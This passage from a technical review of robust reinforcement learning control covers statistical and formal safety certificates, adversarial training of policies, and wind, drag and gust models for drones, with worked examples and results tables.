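| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | Not verified |

Under these limits, a policy could still fail once in every ten to fifteen runs, though the true rates may be much lower. In another test, the algorithm received briefly trained policies and could not verify any of them unchanged. When allowed to retrain them, it certified the linear system at 96.7% and the obstacle task at 80.9%, but still failed to certify the pendulum.

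The probabilities are only as accurate as the assumed noise distribution, and they don't apply to an attacker who chooses each push. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extend the method to continuous-time plants. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) also belong to this line of work.

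### What failure-free test runs prove

Counting failures in test runs gives a limit on the failure rate without requiring equations for the system's dynamics. If a policy fails in a fraction q of all runs, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/N. After N runs without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

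Showing that a policy fails on fewer than one in a thousand flights takes 3,000 flights without a failure, or 50 hours of flying if each flight lasts a minute. Showing a rate below one in a million takes more than five years of continuous flying. Simulation is faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in real flight.

The rule also assumes that nobody chose the policy because of its test results. Suppose a team tests twenty policies for 100 flights each, and each has a true failure rate of 3%. The chance that at least one policy completes its 100 flights without a failure is 62%. If the team chooses a policy because it had no failures, it needs new flights to measure that policy's failure rate.

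The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. It does not cover an attacker, as the random tests on the cart-pole showed, or a change in the weather, so a thousand safe flights in light wind set no limit on the failure rate in a storm.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the results of earlier runs to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a team flies a drone 99 times, records its largest distance from the planned path on each flight, and takes the 95th smallest of these distances as the limit. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 flights, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%. This holds for any policy and any distribution, and requires only that the flights be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability.

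The team should record one number per flight, because successive readings from the same flight are not exchangeable. One gust affects many readings in a row. A limit that holds for 95% of individual readings would also allow an average of five violations per second at 100 readings per second.

The 95% is an average over all conditions. If one flight in ten is in strong wind, the limit could hold on every calm flight but only half of the windy ones.

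*When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that a guarantee calibrated under one distribution may no longer hold under another. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to widen the limit in advance. If new conditions can move at most 3% of the probability, a limit that covers 98% of flights in the old conditions still covers at least 95% in the new ones. If they can move 5%, no finite limit is enough to guarantee 95% coverage, because all of those flights might exceed it. The remedy also requires knowing the size of the shift, which can't be determined from calibration flights in the old conditions.

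Adaptive methods instead update the limit during operation. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026), for example, re-estimates it as new data arrive. But *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that such methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the control loop. A method that keeps violations to 5% of the time in the long run allows three seconds of violations per minute on average, but these could be concentrated in the period when a storm arrives.

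Retraining can also cause a distribution shift because a new policy visits different states, so the old measurements may no longer describe its errors. The method in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* limits how much each update can change the distribution, so the guarantee carries over to the new policy.

### Reward floors and crashes

| Certificate | Property | Model needed | Disturbances covered | Time span | Certain or probabilistic |
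|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lütjens and colleagues | Action has the best worst-case estimate | Accurate Q-network | Reading errors up to a fixed size | One step | Certain for the network's estimates |
| Kumar and colleagues | Average reward above a floor | None, only runs | Reading errors of limited total energy | One run | 95% confidence |
| Wu and colleagues, search | Total reward above a floor | Deterministic simulator | Reading errors up to ε at each step | One run | Probabilistic, from sampled averages |
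| Žikelić and colleagues | Target reached before any unsafe state | Equations and noise distribution | Random noise | Until the target | Proven probability |
| N runs without failure | Failure rate below 3/N | None, only runs | Same distribution as the tests | One run | 95% confidence |
| Conformal limit | A measured quantity stays below a limit | None, only runs | Same distribution as the calibration | One run | Chosen probability, such as 95% |

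A lower bound on the average reward can hold even if some runs end in a crash. In the pedestrian task of Lütjens and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision subtracts 0.25. A policy that collides in one run out of ten and reaches the goal in the others still averages 0.875. A larger collision penalty would lower that average, but a bound on the average still wouldn't guarantee that every run avoids a crash.

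Worst-case limits on a drone's state rule out a collision with a wall for every disturbance in a specified set. They don't show whether the drone performs its task, since a drone that never takes off also stays within the limits. They also don't give the probability of failure when a disturbance falls outside the set.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee. If a conformal limit covers the strongest gust of a flight with probability 95%, and an invariant set guarantees safety against every sequence of gusts within that limit, then the drone stays safe with probability at least 95% on the next flight in the same conditions. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar idea during operation by updating an estimate of the largest disturbance and passing it to a robust safety controller.

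## Training policies to withstand disturbances

When an attack succeeds or a verifier finds no certificate, engineers usually retrain the policy with disturbances in the simulator. The three main ways to do this have different objectives. Let R(π, w) be the total reward that policy π earns under disturbance sequence w.

- **Random disturbances:** maximise the average of R(π, w) over randomly drawn w.
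- **A learned opponent:** maximise the minimum of R(π, w) over all allowed w.
- **Restricted policies:** maximise the average of R(π, w), but only over policies that a proof shows to be safe.

A drone moving along a line illustrates the difference between average and worst-case deviation. At each step, the policy moves the drone by u = −k · y to keep it at position 0, where y is a position reading that is off by 0.1 in a random direction. On one step in a hundred, on average, a gust also pushes the drone by 1 in a random direction. The average squared deviation is then 0.01 · (1 + k²) / (k · (2 − k)). In the worst case, a gust pushes the drone in the same direction at every step, and for k up to 1 the deviation can approach 1/k + 0.1.

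| Objective | Best k | Average squared deviation | Worst-case deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 0.62 | 0.0162 | 1.72 |
| Best worst case | 1 | 0.0200 | 1.10 |
| Best average with a worst case of at most 1.35 | 0.8 | 0.0171 | 1.35 |

Training on random gusts leads to a gentle policy, because gusts are rare and a gentle policy reacts less to errors in the readings. The restricted policy performs slightly worse on average but much better in the worst case. In this example, a formula gives the worst case for every k. With a neural network, engineers must approximate the minimum or find a set of safe policies that they can describe.

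### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the minimum with a second neural network that pushes the robot. They reason that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For instance, unexpectedly high friction resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion. A policy that withstands all such forces should therefore also cope with the wrong friction or mass. Training goes as follows:

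1. Give the policy and the opponent random weights.
2. Hold the opponent fixed, run the simulation with both networks acting, and update the policy to raise the reward.
3. Hold the policy fixed and update the opponent to lower the same reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 500 times for most tasks.

The designer decides where the opponent can push and how hard. It pushes both feet of the two-legged Walker2d and the single foot of the one-legged Hopper. The opponent has to keep learning because a policy can adapt too closely to a fixed opponent, as the retrained ANYmal policy did when it had only been pushed towards one side. But training the two in alternation may not converge. If the policy learns to brace against pushes from the left, the opponent can learn to push from the right, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

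Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. On four simulated robots, policies trained with an opponent earned a higher average reward without any disturbance than ordinarily trained policies. The advantage was less clear for the best single policies. The best opponent-trained policy earned 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinarily trained policy, and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093. On Hopper and Swimmer, the best opponent-trained policies earned slightly less than the best ordinarily trained ones. The opponent-trained policies also kept more of their reward when the experimenters changed the robot's mass or the friction.

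The policies trained against opponents also did better against newly trained opponents, though these pushed in the same places as the training opponents. Some of the pushes the opponents learned were not obvious. For example, when the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the opponent pushed in the direction of motion. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the policy could have steadied the pole by slowing the cart.

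### Charging the opponent for its pushes

Pinto and colleagues present their method as a form of H-infinity control and build on a 2005 method by Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya. In the classical H-infinity game, the opponent may push as hard as it likes but pays for the energy it uses. Training then looks for the policy that minimises

max over w of the sum of ( |e[t]|² − γ² · |w[t]|² ),

where e is the error that matters. If this maximum is zero for a system that starts at rest, the energy gain is at most γ. The gentle drone from earlier, with a = 0.9, has an energy gain of 10. A constant push of 1 eventually produces a squared error of 100 per step. At γ = 12 each step costs the opponent 144, so pushing doesn't pay. At γ = 8 it costs only 64, and the opponent's score grows without limit.

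For a legged robot, e could be the error in speed and tilt, and w a horizontal push on the body. The policy would then have to keep the error small under light pushes but could stagger under heavy ones. A fall breaks the bound for any γ, because a robot on the ground keeps accumulating error after the push ends. Any robot will fall if pushed hard enough, so the bound can hold only for pushes below a certain size. Beating a learned opponent does not prove that a policy meets the bound.

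### When the opponent is too strong

Suppose the plant is x[t+1] = 1.1 · x[t] + u + w, with commands u of up to 0.6 and pushes w of up to 0.7 in either direction. An opponent that chooses the pushes can drive x out of any range, whatever the policy does. Every policy then has the same worst outcome, so training on that outcome can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Pinto and colleagues also note that very large forces bias the data. If almost every run ends in an early fall, the data contain little ordinary walking.

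A somewhat weaker opponent can make the policy overly cautious. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a bridge in calm air, loses 5 for crossing in the worst gusts, and earns nothing for waiting. Waiting has the best worst-case score, even if such gusts occur only once in a million crossings.

The simplest remedy is to limit how often or how strongly the opponent acts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (Deshpande, Minai and Kumar, 2021) lets the opponent replace the policy's motor commands on only 10% of steps, because a larger share made training difficult. Shi and colleagues retrained the DARPA policy with a 5% probability of meeting learned attacks instead of random disturbances, and warn that a high proportion of attacks can make the robot overcautious. *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, by Wei, Jiang and colleagues, trains a controller together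 with its Lyapunov function and limits the range of the opponent's actions, because a stronger opponent could leave the system no stable point to settle at.

A fixed limit treats open terrain and a narrow bridge alike. Schott and colleagues therefore scale each attack to the state. Their rule requires that a policy adapted to the attack can still earn at least

worst + α · ( normal − worst ),

where "normal" is the best achievable reward without an attack and "worst" the best achievable under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, an attack must leave at least −5 + 0.6 · 15 = 4 points for crossing the bridge, so crossing beats waiting. With α = 0.3 the floor is −0.5, and an attack that reaches it makes waiting the better choice again.

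The exact rule requires the best policy for every possible attack, which nobody can compute for a walking robot. Schott and colleagues instead use a slightly older copy of the policy and train another network to predict its reward for each state and attack size. At every step, they test 40 sizes and find the largest that satisfies the rule. They then draw the actual size at random, mostly below that value, so that the predictor also trains on other sizes.

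The method was tested by retraining a HalfCheetah policy against false measurements. Training at one fixed attack size produced policies that handled that size well but not much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the size at random, regardless of the state, protected against a wider range of attacks. Scaling the size according to the state, with α = 0.6, did better than random sizes at every attack strength tested, and also without an attack. These results come from three training runs per setting on a single simulated robot, and the method has not yet been tested against changes in the forces on a robot.

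### Action-robust training

Another way to avoid an unstable contest is to do without the second player. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider an attacker that adds an error δ of at most ε to each motor command. Many reinforcement learning methods already train a critic, which estimates future reward much as a Q-network does. Nie and colleagues add a second critic that assumes the worst error at every later step:

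Q_adv(x, u) = r + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv( x′, π(x′) + δ ).

As before, r is the reward, x′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The update takes the minimum at every step, so the estimate accounts for errors that build up over time. Nie and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the true worst-case value, and that alternating it with policy updates leads to the policy with the best worst-case value. In practice they approximate the minimum by following the critic's gradient, so the proof does not apply to the trained networks.

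The algorithm updates the policy with a weighted mix of both critics, but their gradients can conflict. When they do, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) become (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1). Updating the policy along their average improves both critics' estimates. On Hopper, leaving out this correction lowered the ordinary reward from 3,618 to 3,073.

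The table compares rewards without an attack and under the study's strongest attack, which uses a critic trained separately against each finished policy. The "trained opponent" column shows the better of two variants of an earlier method. Deshpande and colleagues used one of these variants for their drone.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Random action noise | Trained opponent | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
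| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the trained opponent reduced the policy's ordinary reward by more than 80% and also lowered its reward under attack. The second critic gave the highest figures throughout, but Nie and colleagues tuned its settings for each task. Its protection is also only partial, since its Walker2d policy still loses three quarters of its reward under the strongest attack.

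Training with random noise has had mixed results. It tripled Ant's reward under the strongest attack but did not help HalfCheetah. With a different learning algorithm, it lowered Walker2d's reward under that attack from 1,319 to 899.

### Projecting each action onto a safe set

None of the methods so far guarantees anything about the finished policy. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, build the guarantee into the policy with a final layer that corrects unsafe actions. They assume that the plant follows

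rate of change of x = A·x + B·u + G·w, with |w| ≤ |C·x|,

where A, B, C and G are known matrices. A more general version lets the limit on w depend on the command too.

They first use a semidefinite program to design a linear controller u = K·x, together with a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that proves it stable. The network may then choose any action that makes V fall at a relative rate of at least κ, whatever the allowed disturbance. The worst disturbance adds 2 · |GᵀPx| · |C·x| to the rate at which V changes. At a given state, this reduces the whole condition to one linear inequality, ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with

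η = 2BᵀPx and ζ = −xᵀ(2PA + κP)x − 2 · |GᵀPx| · |C·x|.

If the network's proposed action û satisfies the inequality, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the layer moves it to the nearest action that does:

u = û − η · (ηᵀû − ζ) / (ηᵀη).

For example, suppose a plant's state x changes at the rate x + u + w, where |w| ≤ 0.5 · |x|. With V = x² and κ = 1, η is 2 and ζ is −4 at x = 1, so every command u of −2 or below is safe. The layer leaves a proposed command of −3 unchanged but changes −1.4 to −2. A safe action always exists because the linear controller's command satisfies the condition. The correction is also part of the network during training, so training optimizes the network's performance with the correction applied.

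Donti and colleagues tested the layer on five simulated systems: two random linear models with five states each, a cart-pole, a quadrotor in a vertical plane and a small electricity grid. The table gives each controller's cost, where lower is better, in ordinary conditions and under a disturbance computed to do that controller the most harm. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| System | PPO | Trained opponent | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
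|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model, limit on w independent of u | 21 / diverged | 27 / diverged | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random model, limit on w depends on u | 82 / diverged | 147 / diverged | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172 | 8.3 / 41 | 10.2 / 42 | 8.4 / 16 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 12.2 / 63 | 13.8 / 65 | 8.3 / 27 |
| Electricity grid | 0.61 / diverged | 0.67 / 2.2 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.9 |

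A standard linear controller without robust design diverged on all five systems. A network trained by planning with the true equations diverged on every system except the quadrotor. Pinto and colleagues' method diverged on both random models and often became unstable during training. A robust predictive controller failed only on the quadrotor, a failure that Donti and colleagues attribute to numerical errors. The projected policies stayed stable throughout, including during training.

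With PPO, the guarantee raised the ordinary cost by 57% on the first random model, 17% on the cart-pole and 8% on the quadrotor, with no real increase on the other two systems. The increase was much larger for the network trained on the true equations, whose cost rose from 2.5 to 11.0 on the quadrotor and more than fourfold on both random models. Even so, both projected networks had a lower ordinary cost than the robust linear controller on every system.

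A stable policy could still perform poorly in the worst case. On the electricity grid, the projected PPO policy's worst-case cost was nine times that of the robust linear controller. The projection ensures that the state settles, but it does not limit the cost accumulated before then, which includes control effort.

The disturbance set also excludes steady wind, because the largest disturbance it allows shrinks as the system nears the target and is zero there. This limit suits modelling errors, such as the difference between a pendulum's true motion and a linear approximation of it. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the guarantee also requires the system to start close enough to the target for the linear approximation's error limits to hold.

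### The evidence on whether disturbed training helps

Many engineers simply add random pushes to the simulator instead of using proofs or opponents. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Javeed and López Jiménez (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, a student project at Lund University, trained a small drone to fly to a point one metre above its start, with and without random pushes. In simulated tests, the policy trained without pushes did at least as well as the one trained with them, and it did better under sideways pushes. Stronger pushes kept training from converging.

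Several features of that experiment could hide a benefit. The network only chose the next movement, of up to about 5 cm along each axis, and a conventional controller carried it out. That controller may have corrected for most of the push before the network had to respond. The pushes kept changing direction in training but were constant in the tests, and a policy that handles one kind of timing well can be weak against another. Finally, the score measured distance from the target over the whole flight, and some sideways pushes improved it, apparently by helping the drone arrive sooner.

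In simulation, Deshpande and colleagues' policy earned more reward than an ordinarily trained one when they varied the drone's mass from half to double its training value and added random errors to the motor commands. They compare these errors to wind, but each error lasts only a hundredth of a second and has no preferred direction, so the test doesn't show how the drone would handle a steady wind.

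The results for walking robots are stronger because the tests included newly trained attackers. In simulation, Shi and colleagues took the policy trained with random pushes and retrained it on learned attacks, after which toppling the robot took more force. The retrained DARPA policy also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. Retraining barely affected ordinary walking, changing the average speed error by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains.

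*Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* (Andres, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) tested wind most directly. In the AirSim simulator, a drone had to pass within half a metre of every waypoint on four courses. Its network chose a velocity ten times a second, and a conventional flight controller carried it out. The test wind blew horizontally at 10 m/s and kept changing direction. For two of the training winds, the table gives the range of results across three intervals between changes in the wind, from 0.5 to 3 seconds.

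| Training | Courses completed in wind | Courses completed in calm air | Average steps in calm air |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 82% | 100% | 66 |
| Wind of 5 m/s | 85–92% | 100% | 69–78 |
| Wind of 10 m/s | 84–98% | 88–98% | 86–105 |
| Wind of 0 to 10 m/s | 78% | 96% | 81 |
| Wind of 0 to 10 m/s, with wind readings | 98% | 100% | 70 |
| Waypoints within 0.1 m, apparently no wind | 100% | 100% | 58 |

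Policies trained with wind usually performed better in wind but flew the drone more slowly in calm air. A policy with no information about the wind has to compromise between the two conditions. Giving the policy wind measurements removed most of that compromise. Few small drones carry a wind sensor, but a controller can estimate the wind from the drone's motion.

The most successful policy was apparently trained without wind. In training it received its bonus only for passing within 10 cm of each waypoint, so in the test it could be blown a further 40 cm off course and still succeed. Much of the benefit of wind training on this task may therefore come from flying more precisely. Training with a tighter waypoint tolerance would help less against gusts strong enough to overpower the motors.

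Small differences in the table mean little. Each percentage comes from about 120 flights across three training runs, so chance alone gives it a standard error of up to about four points, and differences between training runs add to that. Andres and colleagues also report the best of about twenty checkpoints for each method, chosen using the test results, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

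The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of their disagreement, but part of it is probably that some ordinary policies had more room to improve. The ordinary policy failed on almost a fifth of the windy courses in AirSim, whereas the CrazyFlie policy already coped with its test pushes. A study that tests only with random disturbances can also miss most of the benefit. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the second critic raised the Ant's reward by 6% under random errors and almost fourfold under the strongest attack.

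## Wind: forces, certified limits and flight tests

Weather forecasts give wind in metres per second, but most of the certificates above limit a force or an acceleration. Comparing the two requires a model of how moving air pushes on a drone. The usual formula for drag is

F_w = ½ · ρ · C_dA · |v_air − v| · (v_air − v),

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), v_air is the velocity of the wind and v that of the drone. The drag area C_dA combines the drone's size with its shape.

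### Drag depends on the drone's own motion

A 5 m/s wind exerts enough drag on a hovering 2 kg drone to accelerate it at 0.23 m/s², assuming a drag area of 0.03 m². If the drone flies into the same wind at a ground speed of 10 m/s, its airspeed is 15 m/s and the drag is nine times as strong. There is no drag when the drone drifts with the wind.

Most proofs treat wind as an external force that doesn't depend on the drone's motion. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a constant force could keep accelerating the drone, whereas real wind can't carry it faster than the wind itself. But a force limit calculated for a hovering drone is too low for the same drone flying upwind. Anyone who converts a wind speed into a force limit must therefore also state the drone's top speed.

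*Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) uses a different formula for the 28-gram Crazyflie, in which all the drag comes from the rotors. The force on each rotor is proportional to how fast the rotor spins and to the speed of the air relative to it, so doubling the wind speed doubles the drag instead of quadrupling it. With the paper's coefficients, a wind of 10 m/s accelerates a hovering Crazyflie by about 3 m/s², whereas the quadratic formula gives only 0.9 m/s² for the 2 kg drone.

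Wind also rotates a drone. In the Crazyflie model, the rotors sit 5 mm above the centre of mass, so a uniform wind tips the drone downwind, and its own thrust then pushes it further in that direction. At 10 m/s, the drone would tip by about 7° in the first tenth of a second if the motors did not respond. The correction requires only a small difference in thrust between the two sides, about 5% of the drone's weight. A gust that hits one side harder than the other adds to the rotation. Models in which wind acts only on the centre of mass omit these effects. The certified quadrotor of Wei and colleagues, which moves in a vertical plane, has a wind term for horizontal motion but none for vertical motion or rotation.

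### Steady wind, gusts and turbulence

The policy from the Lyapunov example commands an acceleration of −2p − 3s for position p and speed s. In the simplest case, a steady wind of 10 m/s, the 2 kg drone would come to rest 46 cm downwind of its target, where the policy's command balances the drag. Under a common rule, wind speed grows with the seventh root of height, so the wind is 39% faster at 100 m than at 10 m, and the drag is nearly twice as strong.

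Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, sets out the standard models for wind that changes. A discrete gust rises smoothly to a peak and falls again. If w_m is the peak speed, d_m the length of the gust and s the distance that the drone has penetrated into it, the added wind is

(w_m / 2) · (1 − cos(2π · s / d_m)).

Engineers call this a 1-cosine gust. At 8 m/s, a gust 5 m long passes a hovering drone in about 0.6 seconds, and one 50 m long takes about 6 seconds.

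The Dryden model describes continuous turbulence by filtering random noise. For the component along the mean wind, a version in discrete time is

g[t+1] = a · g[t] + σ · √(1 − a²) · n[t], with a = e^(−V · Δt / L).

Here g is the deviation from the mean wind, σ its standard deviation, V the drone's airspeed, L the typical length of an eddy, and n[t] a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. With V = 8 m/s and L = 10 m, a deviation fades to about a third of its size in 1.25 seconds. The components across the wind need a slightly longer filter. The von Kármán model is similar, but its fast fluctuations weaken with frequency at the rate turbulence theory predicts.

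Both models are Gaussian and keep the same statistics throughout a flight, but real wind does neither. Huang points to gusts that come in bursts and to organised structures such as vortices. One of the simulated winds in the study adds vortices and sudden fronts to ordinary turbulence, which makes extreme gusts more common without raising the overall variance.

It is not clear how much this realism matters for training. Huang trained policies in five kinds of simulated wind, from none to a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground, and tested every policy in all five at up to 12 m/s. For a racing drone in hover, the training wind made little difference, and policies trained on 1-cosine gusts came first in every test. The same ranking held for a 27-gram drone. A conventional controller, tuned once, never crashed. Huang concludes that the drone's robustness is limited by its available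 thrust, not by the realism of the wind. However, the training gusts were 5 to 50 m long, and Huang writes that a quadrotor responds most to gusts of one to ten rotor diameters. For a racing drone 22 cm across, that is at most about 2 m.

Aviation rules use both kinds of model. According to Huang, the European specification CS-25.341 pairs 1-cosine gusts with continuous von Kármán turbulence. A 1-cosine gust has a stated peak, which suits a worst-case proof, while continuous turbulence suits a statistical one. But CS-25.341 concerns gust loads on large aeroplanes, not the behaviour of a drone's policy, so a drone maker who offered a certificate as evidence would have to justify the certificate's wind limit separately.

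### Choosing a largest gust

A Gaussian model has no largest gust, so a worst-case proof has to cut off the distribution at some limit. Where that limit is set determines how often the wind will exceed it. Suppose the mean wind is 8 m/s, σ is 0.8 m/s and L is 10 m. The table gives the average time until a Dryden wind, starting from its mean, first exceeds each limit.

| Limit | Wind speed | Average time until the wind exceeds it | Drag on the hovering 2 kg drone |
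|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3σ | 10.4 m/s | 2 minutes | 1.0 m/s² |
| Mean + 4σ | 11.2 m/s | 40 minutes | 1.2 m/s² |
| Mean + 5σ | 12.0 m/s | 2 days | 1.3 m/s² |
| Mean + 6σ | 12.8 m/s | 13 months | 1.5 m/s² |

A limit of three standard deviations is common, but the wind would exceed it during almost any flight. Raising the limit to six requires the proof to cover 50% more force, and the wind then exceeds the limit about once a year.

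A limit of this kind also makes the guarantee probabilistic, because the wind may exceed it. If a proof covers every wind up to 12.0 m/s, a 20-minute flight has about a 99.3% probability of staying within the proof's assumptions. That figure assumes the Dryden model and a correct forecast of the mean wind. Large gusts are more common in real wind than the model predicts, so the wind would exceed the limit sooner on average.

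### From wind speed to a certified limit

The conversion from wind to acceleration takes one line. For the 2 kg drone in a wind of 10 m/s,

½ · 1.225 · 0.03 · 10² / 2 = 0.92 m/s².

The certified quadrotor of Wei and colleagues also has a mass of 2 kg, and their proof holds for horizontal wind accelerations up to 0.003 m/s². By the drag formula, that limit corresponds to a wind of about 0.6 m/s, which makes smoke drift but hardly moves leaves. A 10 m/s wind produces an acceleration about 300 times the certified limit.

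The 0.6 m/s figure is only illustrative because it assumes a drag area of 0.03 m². Half that area would give 0.8 m/s, and twice the area would give 0.4 m/s. The 0.6 m/s figure is probably too high, since the formula omits rotor drag, which falls more slowly than the square of the speed and so matters most in light wind. However, Wei and colleagues assumed the limit of 0.003 at the outset, so their method might be able to certify a higher limit.

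Strictly, the certificate doesn't cover every flight in still air. The equations contain no drag, so the wind term has to account for it. The box of states that Wei and colleagues analyse includes horizontal speeds of up to 0.9 m/s, at which drag in still air would be about 0.007 m/s², more than twice the certified limit. This drag slows the drone down and is unlikely to cause a failure, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

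The theory offers a remedy because it allows the limit on the disturbance to vary with the state, although the quadrotor example uses a constant. An engineer could put ordinary drag into the equations of motion and let the limit grow with the drone's speed. The verifier would then have to prove that V decreases under much larger forces.

### Estimating the force and cancelling it

A controller can estimate the wind's force on the drone and command an opposing force, instead of waiting until the wind has moved the drone. To estimate the force, it compares the drone's measured motion with the motion that gravity and thrust should produce, and attributes the difference to a disturbance f. Control engineers call this estimator a disturbance observer.

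Suppose an observer moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the newest measured value at each step. Its error e then follows

e[t+1] = 0.9 · e[t] + ( f[t+1] − f[t] ).

If f changes by at most r per step, the error settles at 10 · r or less. A steady wind causes no lasting error as long as the motors are strong enough to counter it. The assumption now limits how fast the disturbance changes instead of its size.

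Whether the error limit is useful then depends on the gust's length. Suppose the 2 kg drone is hovering in an 8 m/s wind when a gust adds another 4 m/s, and the observer runs 50 times a second. In a gust 50 m long, the drag changes by about 0.4 m/s² per second halfway up the rise, and the limit on the error is about 0.07 m/s². In a gust 5 m long, the drag changes ten times as fast, and the limit rises to 0.74 m/s². That is as large as the gust's whole effect, so the limit guarantees nothing useful. The continuous-time Dryden model doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its rate of change has no upper limit.

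A neural network can reduce the error by supplying a prediction f_N of part of the disturbance f, so that the observer only has to follow f − f_N. If the network correctly predicts 80% of every change, the limit on the error falls by 80%. If it predicts a change of half the true size in the wrong direction, the limit rises by 50%.

### Neural-Fly

The best-known system with a learned wind model is Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) present in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*. It is based on the observations that aerodynamic effects in different winds share a structure and that only a few numbers differ from one wind to the next.

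The drag formula shows why this is plausible. For the 2 kg drone moving at speed v in the direction of a faster wind, the acceleration in m/s² is

0.92 − 0.184 · v + 0.0092 · v² in a wind of 10 m/s, and

0.23 − 0.092 · v + 0.0092 · v² in a wind of 5 m/s.

The building blocks 1, v and v² are the same in both cases, and only their weights change. Real aerodynamics is more complicated, so O'Connell and colleagues use a neural network to learn the building blocks from just twelve minutes of flight data. During a flight, the network stays fixed and a fast rule adjusts only the building blocks' weights, which takes much less data and computation than retraining the network.

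The team flew the system in a wind tunnel at wind speeds up to 12.1 m/s. The drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers did. The top wind speed is about 20 times the 0.6 m/s calculated above for the certified quadrotor, though the drones differ.

O'Connell and colleagues also prove exponential stability, from which they derive robustness guarantees. Exponential stability means that an error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in each unit of time. As in the Lyapunov proofs, if some of the wind force is left uncorrected, the drone stays within a region around its path but may not converge to it. With the policy −2p − 3s, a remainder of at most 0.1 m/s² can move a drone at most 5 cm from rest, whatever its timing. A guarantee in centimetres therefore needs a limit on the remaining force. Flight data can show how large the remainder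 was in the winds tested, but not how large it will be in untested winds.

### Neural-ESO

A learned prediction can be wrong in new surroundings, so Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, run a conventional extended state observer (ESO) alongside the network to correct its errors. The observer treats the unknown force as one more state to estimate. Zhang and colleagues first fly with the observer alone and train the network to reproduce its estimates. In later flights, the controller cancels the sum of the network's prediction and the observer's correction.

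The network creates a new feedback path. Its inputs include the drone's height, speed and thrust, so any motion changes its prediction, which changes the command and thus the motion. Zhang and colleagues limit this effect by capping how steeply the network's output can change with its input. The feedback through the network is then at most proportional to this cap, L_N. They use the small-gain argument described earlier to show that, with suitable controller settings, the tracking and estimation errors end up below a fixed limit and stay there.

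The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The true disturbance changes at a limited rate.
- The command changes at a limited rate.
- The planned path has limited speed and acceleration.

The team's software enforces the second by capping the change between steps, and the designer controls the third. The first concerns the air, and the flights did not establish a value for it. The first is also slightly circular, because the disturbance depends on the drone's position and speed. Its rate of change therefore depends on how violently the drone moves, which is part of what the theorem is meant to limit.

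The flights tested ground effect, the extra lift close to the ground, rather than wind. The drone's standard PX4 autopilot carried out the commands. The table gives height error in centimetres, as the average final error over five trials for the landings and the RMS error over five rounds for the figure-eight.

| Flight | No correction | Network only | Observer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
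| Landing on flat ground, as in training | 11.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Landing beside a slope | Not given | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Fast figure-eight near the ground | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

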